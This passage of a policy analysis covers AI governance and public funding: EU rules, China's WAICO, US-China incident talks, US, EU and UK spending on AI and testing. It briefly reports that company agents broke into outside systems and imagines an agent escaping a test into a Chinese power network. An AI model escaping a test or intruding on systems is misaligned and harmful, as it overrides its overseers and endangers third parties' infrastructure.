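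Software is easier to divide between markets. In 2024 Apple withheld its new AI features from European iPhones, and Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Both companies found it cheaper or safer to leave Europe out temporarily than to change the product for everyone.

For frontier models, some parts of EU law are more likely than others to have effects outside the EU. Testing is hard to separate by country, because a developer that measures a model's knowledge of pathogens for the AI Office also has the result for every other market. If it then fixes a fault in the model itself, users everywhere benefit. Filters and access limits are much easier to vary by country, because the company can check where a user is. Incident reports go to the AI Office, and other governments may never see them.

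It is also unclear how much of the testing is due to EU law. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before the act became law, and the code draws heavily on such frameworks. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has extra safety duties for models above a computing threshold. Both it and California's law resemble the European act, but all three could have been modelled on the companies' frameworks.

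The claim that one way of working will spread is therefore partly right for tests but much weaker for safeguards and reporting. The EU's market also gives it less power than the US government has. If the Commission restricted a model, people outside the EU could still use it, whereas the US Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 cut off Claude Fable 5 for all users, including Europeans.

American pressure could weaken the effect further. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. An order to withdraw a leading American model would risk a trade dispute as well as a lawsuit. This may be one reason the Commission, which also signed the leaders' September appeal, is interested in a global agreement. Uuk reports that Brussels hoped for one after the American midterm elections.

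### China's action plan

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan. Most of the Chinese plan's thirteen points concern ways to spread the technology, such as building data centres and networks, sharing data, supporting open-source communities and helping poorer countries train people.

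One point in the plan covers safety and calls for timely risk assessments, systems for testing and evaluation, and sharing of information about threats. The plan sets no capability threshold, doesn't mention inspectors, and doesn't specify what should happen to a model that performs badly.

China controls AI releases at home more tightly than the EU does. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public, which works much like licensing. The assessment concentrates on banned content, including political content. Chinese officials also recognise other dangers, and a voluntary safety framework from September 2025 discusses weapons knowledge and loss of control. The government could require tests for those dangers, but it has not asked other countries to do so in its international proposals.

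### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same 2025 conference, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Countries normally have to ratify such an agreement after signing it, and Xinhua gives no date for its entry into force.

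According to Xinhua, the agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" through international cooperation. In a speech the next day, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars, and promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted AI to remain under human control but opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover it. The last remark was probably aimed at American limits on chip exports, which the US government justifies on security grounds.

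The emphasis on access has merit. A government with few AI specialists gets more from a training place than from a report on how well an American model can hack, and it may need to train more specialists before it can judge such a report. But its hospitals and banks are as exposed to cyberattacks as other countries' are, and probably less well defended, so it also has an interest in other countries' testing.

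WAICO could combine the two aims by offering computing power or training to members that agreed to common tests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered countries that accepted inspections a share in peaceful nuclear technology. The tests would apply mainly to Chinese models, however, because China is the only named member whose companies build models close to the frontier. If Beijing let WAICO's evaluators publish a bad result about a Chinese model, that would be strong evidence that the organisation was more than a way for China to win friends and customers.

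Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later Kazakhstan also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which demands mandatory testing, so its government evidently sees no need to choose between the two. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

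The US government sees Chinese technology mainly as a competitor and a threat. According to Frudd (2026, *Bessent*), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. That is hard to believe, because American companies admitted over the summer that their own agents had broken into outside systems.

### The American and Chinese talks

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Asia Times (2026) cites Chinese commentators who thought the US government wanted the talks because it feared losing ground after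 28 countries joined China's initiative in Shanghai.

After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Two days after the Chinese statement, China's foreign ministry said it still regarded the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

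Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said each country would promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. UDN reports that the governments set the next round of talks for 27 November.

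If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American military. A quick message could prevent that, but the officials would need a reason to believe it, since an escaped agent would also be a convenient excuse for real hacking. To convince them, the Americans might have to hand over the agent's records, which could reveal how the company builds and tests its models. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects such information.

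Triolo also points out that each government first needs rules that make its own companies report incidents. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind for frontier developers. A channel between governments also works only if both sides answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

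The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that both men had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in a written statement.

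In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in writing. The new understanding is broader but much vaguer. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine takes part in the decision, but is unlikely to catch a mistake.

Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. At the same summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he means that the United States and China should each regulate their own companies and exchange information. That arrangement would leave little role for a UN inspectorate or for WAICO.

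Running the dialogue through the trade negotiations gives it senior attention but also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for answering an incident warning may be the same ones who have just broken off tariff talks. A separate technical office, staffed around the clock, would be less likely to stop responding.

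## Public money for AI leadership in the United States

American politicians most often justify spending public money on AI by citing competition with China. The money can be used to build AI capability, such as a supercomputer for cancer research, to reduce private investors' risk, such as by guaranteeing a data centre's debts, or to pay for government testing, including evaluators' salaries. An argument for one of these uses may not support the others, because they benefit different people and can go wrong in different ways.

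### A Manhattan Project for general AI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report of 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission described as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the report, quotes the commission as also asking for multiyear contracts and money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Public money would therefore have gone to private developers, much as it went to contractors such as DuPont in the wartime project.

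Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) describes a broad wish in both parties to outcompete China, while neither Congress nor the White House planned much regulation. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak in one respect, because that project, which cost about $2 billion (roughly $35 billion in today's money), built a weapon that no company was trying to build. Several companies are already trying to build AGI with their investors' money, so a public programme would have to add something they can't or won't provide.

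Security is the best candidate for public money. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that frontier research is vulnerable to spying and sabotage, and that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders can't check this claim, but companies probably spend too little on security because the country would bear much of the damage from a theft. Even government control would not guarantee security. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

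*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known objection to a race. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains, a country that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of it, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, attacking its data centres. The threat of sabotage might be enough to deter the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that the United States can't assume it would have a substantial lead.

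This is a good argument against announcing a national bid for dominance, but a weaker one against public money, because a private company close to superintelligence would give rivals the same reason to attack. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while governments might disagree for months about whether a training run was the dangerous one. Bombing a data centre in Texas over a misreading would start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that capable states would threaten such projects anyway and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. Those measures would presumably have to include some shared understanding of which projects are a threat.

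### The Genesis Mission

In his order of 24 November 2025, President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission aims to double the productivity of American science, and neither AGI nor superintelligence is a stated goal. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in one platform for researchers.

The sums attached to the Genesis Mission range from a few hundred million dollars to several billion, depending on whether you count money Congress has provided or money officials have announced. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) reports that the first awards, made in December, were worth over $320 million. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the science policy think tank IFP, traces most of the department's Genesis money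 to its regular budget. The exception is $265 million that Congress specifically added in the 2025 tax and spending law, with $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger figure. More than 15 agencies joined 18 research challenges, from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components. The Energy Department selected 278 projects at the same time. Universities lead 168 of them and companies lead 19, according to the contracting news site GovConWire. In GovConWire's breakdown, about a quarter of the total, over $1.3 billion, is money the Defense Department expected to commit in the 2027 fiscal year, for which Congress had not yet passed a budget.

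Companies and other partners promised a further $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026). That total includes cash, computing credits and access to AI models. A $1 million credit costs the supplier less than $1 million to provide, and the recipient may later become a paying customer.

FedScoop reports that the administration's request for 2027 would give the Department of Energy's Office of Science $7.1 billion, a cut of 13%. IFP writes that the president didn't directly request money for the Genesis mission, whereas the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* asks for new funding for AI supercomputers and the mission. IFP may have been looking for a separate budget line. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said federal research funding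 overall would fall in 2027. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat quoted by AIP, supports the mission but had already warned that cuts to the Energy Department would damage it. She has a point, because an AI tool that suggests new materials is of little use if the laboratory that would test them has lost its staff.

The largest request by far is military. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as part of a $350 billion package that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". In November the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said Congress was "out of time" to pass such a package, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.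 If Republicans don't pass it before the new Congress meets in January, they will need Democratic votes.

### OpenAI's "backstop"

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, the servers inside them and electrical equipment such as transformers. The credit returns 35% of an investment. If the entire cost of a $10 billion data centre qualified, the owner would save $3.5 billion in tax. The company also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment.

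On 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so they accept a lower interest rate. On $100 billion of debt, a rate two percentage points lower would save the borrower $2 billion a year. The guarantee costs the government little unless the borrower defaults, in which case it could cost almost the whole loan.

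Friar withdrew the remark that evening. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". His reason, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025), was that America had at least five major developers of frontier models, and others would take the place of any that failed. He said the government would concentrate on permits and electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials said a backstop was not being considered.

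In a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres. He did not withdraw the request for tax credits. Unlike a guarantee, a tax credit is open to every developer that builds and doesn't commit the government to rescuing any of them. But the Treasury would lose revenue even on data centres that companies would have built anyway.

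In a letter described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that taxpayers would have to rescue it. She offered no direct evidence for this. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, thinks the comparison with banks is wrong because technology companies often fail and others replace them.

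Albergotti and Sacks are probably right about a single company. Their argument is much less convincing if several developers fail together, which could easily happen when they depend on the same chip supplier and on investors with the same hopes. Promises made beforehand may not hold in such a crisis. In September 2008 the American government let the bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt and rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

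### Shares for the public

In 2026 the discussion moved from public support for AI companies to public ownership of them. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents proposals that the company published in April. According to The Next Web (2026), one was a national wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake and get part of its initial money from AI companies. In June President Trump said that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the American public. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) cites a report that officials had discussed having companies hand over shares voluntarily.

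Altman then proposed that every large American developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* says the fund would probably need an act of Congress and values OpenAI's 5% at nearly $43 billion. Divided among all Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $125 each. No other company had agreed to join.

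Senator Bernie Sanders wants half of the voting shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that his office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough for a yearly dividend of $1,000 per person. Paying that dividend would take about 5% of the fund's value each year. Fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their earnings, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money, which would shrink the public's stake.

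The government already holds shares in other industries. In August 2025 it took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. The Pentagon also bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials. During the 2008 crisis, the government took shares in failing companies and later sold them. SAN points out that Intel and MP Materials were not about to collapse and that the government presents these stakes as long-term holdings.

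A donated share costs the taxpayer nothing and gives the public part of any profit, while a loan usually gives it none. The Energy Department lent Tesla $465 million in 2010 and was repaid with interest three years later, but it got no part of the company's subsequent rise in value. The department's loan guarantee for the solar company Solyndra cost taxpayers about half a billion dollars.

The government would have a conflict of interest because it would own part of the companies it tests. Officials who blocked a model would reduce the value of the public's shares, and if the government owned more of one developer than another, they would have a reason to favour it. Altman's 5% idea became public days after the government delayed GPT-5.6, so it looked like an offer to the officials deciding about his product. Thubron reports that Altman first suggested government stakes to Trump in 2025,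 which makes it less likely that he was simply offering a trade. A fund with independent managers and no voting rights would reduce the conflict, though an administration would still know that a falling share price meant smaller dividends for voters.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. This suspicion fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had not discussed government ownership with the administration by July, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Around the start of October, Trump said "I might" when asked whether he would take stakes in the two companies.

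### CAISI's budget

Congress provided "up to" $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. That wording allowed NIST to spend less, but CAISI also got a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer puts CAISI's total for the year at about $15 million.

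That loan explains why comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while AP, which counts only the $10 million, reports about eight times. Both put the British budget at about $80 million to $90 million.

Several larger sums are under discussion for CAISI:

| Sum per year | Where it appears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI by law | Passed the House science committee in June 2026 |
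| $28 million | The president's request for the 2027 fiscal year | Awaiting Congress |
| $100 million | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Sponsors split up the draft in July 2026 |

The first and last are authorisations, which permit spending but don't provide the money. Only an appropriations law can provide it, and Congress hadn't passed one for fiscal year 2027 when that year began in October. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

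Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, said at a July hearing that CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources, mainly to recruit people who could earn far more in industry. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte withdrew an amendment for the larger sum because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

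Support for a bigger CAISI budget is unusually broad. In April, House members (2026) asked the appropriations committees to fund NIST's AI work fully, and OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISI. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, also supports more funding. The obstacle is partly that NIST's wider budget is shrinking. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the administration requesting $17 million more for CAISI while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%. The House committee's version would cut the laboratories slightly further, and NIST's summary of that version gives no separate figure for CAISI.

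These sums are small compared with OpenAI's spending plans. In November 2025 the company expected to build about $1.4 trillion worth of computing infrastructure over eight years, a figure that TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO floats federal 'backstop' for AI infrastructure, sparking immediate controversy* (2025) repeats. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or about $20 million an hour, so CAISI's $10 million would pay for about half an hour.

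The comparison doesn't show how much funding CAISI needs, because testing a model doesn't have to cost as much as building one. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the tokens for UK AISI's ten simulated network attacks with Mythos Preview would have cost at most $10,000.

Staff cost much more. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for 33 people and nothing else, while $28 million pays for 93. CAISI has to divide its staff among cyber, biological and chemical testing, foreign models, research on methods and its agreements with five developers. The SAFE AI Act would add permanent teams inside companies. Even the administration's request would probably not be enough for that, and Obernolte's $100 million looks reasonable.

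### What taxpayers would be buying

The economic case for public funding is strongest where nobody can charge for the result. A better method for testing biological risk helps every developer and every government, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. The case is similar for some of Genesis, such as its work on childhood cancers, which include hundreds of rare subtypes, each with few patients and so a small market for any drug. This argument supports funding CAISI, open scientific data and university research, but it is weak support for funding a data centre that a company will use to sell subscriptions.

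Public access is another reason for public funding. A university that can't afford enough computing power has to study the models that companies choose to share. The National AI Research Resource gives researchers and students computing power and data. Congress provided $30 million for it in 2026, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). At an assumed $30,000 per advanced chip, that would buy 1,000 chips and leave nothing for electricity. A bill to make the programme permanent had been stuck in committee for almost a year when MeriTalk published *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* in January.

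However, public money may enrich companies that don't need it. Warren argues that working people would pay. Supporters can answer that governments have long paid for railways, power lines and defence research that helped private business. That answer is incomplete unless the public gets something specific in return, a question that *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) raises. The government could, for example, require a developer that receives a tax credit to reserve computing time for universities and give CAISI access to its models. Such conditions would suit a subsidy better than a rescue, because the government has little time to bargain in a rescue.

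Critics who fear a faster race should distinguish between uses of the money. Testing doesn't make models more capable, and most of the Genesis challenges would speed up medicine or energy research rather than AI. But one of them is to design more efficient chips "for both AI computing and national security", and the $46 billion for military infrastructure could intensify competition with China. The administration has requested about 60 cents for CAISI for every $1,000 it has requested for that infrastructure. Spending on capability would be easier to defend if spending on testing grew with it.

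Political favouritism is the hardest problem to prevent. Competitions with outside reviewers help, and Genesis chose its 278 projects from a large number of applications. Direct deals are riskier. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in November that the Space Force had given SpaceX, xAI's parent company, two contracts worth a combined $6.45 billion without meaningful competition, The Vanguard USA reports. The committee's defence bill would limit funds for such awards. A similar rule for AI infrastructure would make it harder for officials to reward a friendly developer, but it would not stop Congress from writing a tax credit to suit one.

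## Public money for AI capacity in the European Union and Britain

European and British politicians justify spending on AI more by their countries' dependence on American technology than by competition with China. The EU plans to spend mainly on very large computing sites. Britain is dividing a smaller sum among research computers, support for British AI companies, and UK AISI.

### From €200 billion to €1 billion

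Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, launched InvestAI at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. The initiative aimed to get €200 billion invested in AI, including a new €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). The total was not a public budget, since companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of it in a separate campaign and the EU hoped to add €50 billion.

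A gigafactory, despite its name, is a data centre. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the legal basis for the scheme, defines it as a site that can handle "very large AI models" at every stage, from development to serving users. The first plan was for four sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). The Commission expected four or five groups to express interest, and 77 did.

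By the time the formal call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, the plan was for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, a Czech report, treats this as a halving of the public money. That may be unfair, because the Commission had spoken of "mobilising" the original €20 billion, which could include private money.

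According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*, four medium sites could each get up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Three large sites could each get up to €200 million and then €800 million. The EU's share would therefore total up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and participating countries must at least match it.

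Only the first €1 billion of EU money for gigafactories, 0.5% of InvestAI's headline figure, is a firm commitment. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which has not yet been adopted (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026).

### Buying time on somebody else's computers

The EU and the participating countries promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but they will not pay to build it. The private partners use that promise to help raise money for construction. The EU can commit up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the scheme, wrote in its *FAQs AI Gigafactories* before the call that this equipment includes chips, storage, networking, cooling and software, but not the building or general site utilities.

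If a large site cost €4 billion, including €3 billion for equipment, the EU could promise up to €510 million and the host country the same amount. Together they would cover 34% of the equipment cost but only about 26% of the site's total cost, which excludes staff and electricity. In return, public bodies would get a share of the computing time over about five years.

This arrangement protects taxpayers better than a loan guarantee would. They normally pay as the operator delivers computing time, and an operator that wants money earlier has to provide a bank guarantee. Taxpayers could still pay for computing hours that no public body needs.

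Firm public funding may cover only a small part of the cost of an AI gigafactory. Portugal's government has authorised up to €200 million between 2027 and 2033 and expects the EU to match this in the first phase, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). The government estimates the total investment in the Portuguese part of a joint bid with Spain at about €4 billion, so the two public contributions would cover up to about a tenth of it.

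EuroHPC JU's governing board will choose the winners with help from independent experts and a financial institution. A country must commit its share in advance, but according to the FAQs, national governments will have no role in judging the bids. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reports that companies from the United States, Britain, Japan and India can take part. However, each consortium's coordinating company must have its headquarters and controlling owners in the EU.

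As of 26 November 2026, EuroHPC JU had not awarded any AI gigafactories. It had moved the original deadline of 12 November to 4 February 2027 for medium sites, so that countries could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). For large sites, it had moved the deadline first to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The Commission had hoped to choose the winners by the end of 2025.

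Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that no bids had arrived by 22 October. The deadline was still three weeks away, and bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids is less worrying than the repeated delays. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called one delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) but hoped that projects could start within a year. A site must open within 18 months of the date its contract is signed, so a site with a contract signed in June 2027 could open as late as December 2028.

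The EU already has some smaller public sites. Some of its 19 planned "AI factories", supercomputing centres that also advise start-ups, are running and others are under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

### Britain's action plan

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the British government in January 2025, set a target to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. The resource gives researchers time on publicly funded computers. The largest of these, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Twenty times that would be about 109,000 chips, roughly as many as in one large EU gigafactory, though fewer would be needed if the chips were newer.

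In June 2025 the British government set departmental budgets for the following years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the science department, DSIT, got £2 billion to carry out the action plan, including £240 million for UK AISI. The settlement funds the larger research computers and provides up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, which is meant to build up British AI companies and research. One of the unit's first commitments was up to £8 million for OpenBind, a project that produces data on how drugs attach to proteins.

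Adding these amounts to others that the government announces may count some money twice. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, but the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* says this includes work the funder will do on DSIT's behalf.

In August 2024 Britain's new government shelved plans to spend £500 million on the AI Research Resource and £800 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that its predecessor had announced them without providing the money. It revived the Edinburgh supercomputer in June 2025.

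| Programme | Announced | Committed or budgeted | Spent or built |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money | €1 billion from the EU, which countries must at least match | No awards by 26 November 2026 |
| AI Research Resource | Twentyfold expansion by 2030 | Part of DSIT's settlement | Isambard-AI is running, but its funding predates the action plan |
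| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Up to £8 million for OpenBind in June 2025, among other commitments | The Spending Review sets budgets and doesn't record spending |
| UK AISI | £240 million for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Already testing models, with a budget of £66 million in 2025/26 |

### What sovereignty means here

European politicians use "sovereignty" for several kinds of control. A country might want computers on its own territory, which is mostly what a gigafactory provides. It might also want models that nobody abroad can switch off, legal control over who reads its data, or suppliers that can't stop serving it.

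A European data centre could not have restored Claude Fable 5 when the American government suspended it in June 2026, because Anthropic holds the model's weights. The centre could have kept some services going with an open-weight model or one from France's Mistral, though the replacement would probably have been less capable. Public computing could also help a European company train a better model, but the company would still need researchers, data and customers.

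Control over data depends on who runs the service. Portugal's government says a gigafactory would keep the processing of its most sensitive data under national control. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data from an American provider even when it is stored abroad. Open Future points out that the EU tender allows "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, to be major customers of a gigafactory and run their own services there, and that those services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". If a ministry bought such a service from an American company, American authorities could still demand its data.

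The money does little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Cytera (2026), in *Europe's Gigafactory Miracle*, writes that the chips will come from American firms such as Nvidia and AMD, and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea will make most of them. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware, but these don't bind the American officials who control chip exports. In *AI Gigafactories*, its description of the project, the Commission hopes that steady demand will eventually encourage companies to design and make AI processors in Europe. That would take years, and in the meantime most of the money for chips would go to American suppliers.

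Cytera would rather Europe become too important to bypass, as the Dutch company ASML already is in the machines that print advanced chips, than try to make everything itself. This is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but it has limits. ASML makes crucial light sources in California, which gives the US government influence over the company's exports.

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit faces a different difficulty, because a successful British company can be sold to a foreign buyer. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, in 2014 and still owns it. Ministers can now block some foreign takeovers on national security grounds, but founders and investors may be less willing to build a company in Britain if they expect ministers to do so.

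### Demand, electricity and scale

In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission's AI policy for poor coordination, weak monitoring of projects and the lack of a quantified investment goal, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. InvestAI later set such a goal, but an investment total that includes data centres companies would have built anyway is a poor measure of what the policy achieved.

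*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, supports gigafactories as critical infrastructure. It asks the EU to give serious weight to sovereignty when choosing the winners.

It is less clear whether enough companies will rent the computers. The 77 early proposals show that many groups would like to build a subsidised data centre, but they do not measure demand for using one. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* summarises an article in which participants in the application process doubted the business model and industry experts said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models.

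They also objected to a requirement to split capacity equally between training models and running them, when customers currently want about 30% for training and 70% for running. If a site followed the rule strictly and filled the half reserved for running models, demand in those proportions would use only about 21% of the site's capacity for training, leaving nearly 30% idle. The same chips can usually do both jobs, so the EU could avoid most of this waste by relaxing the rule.

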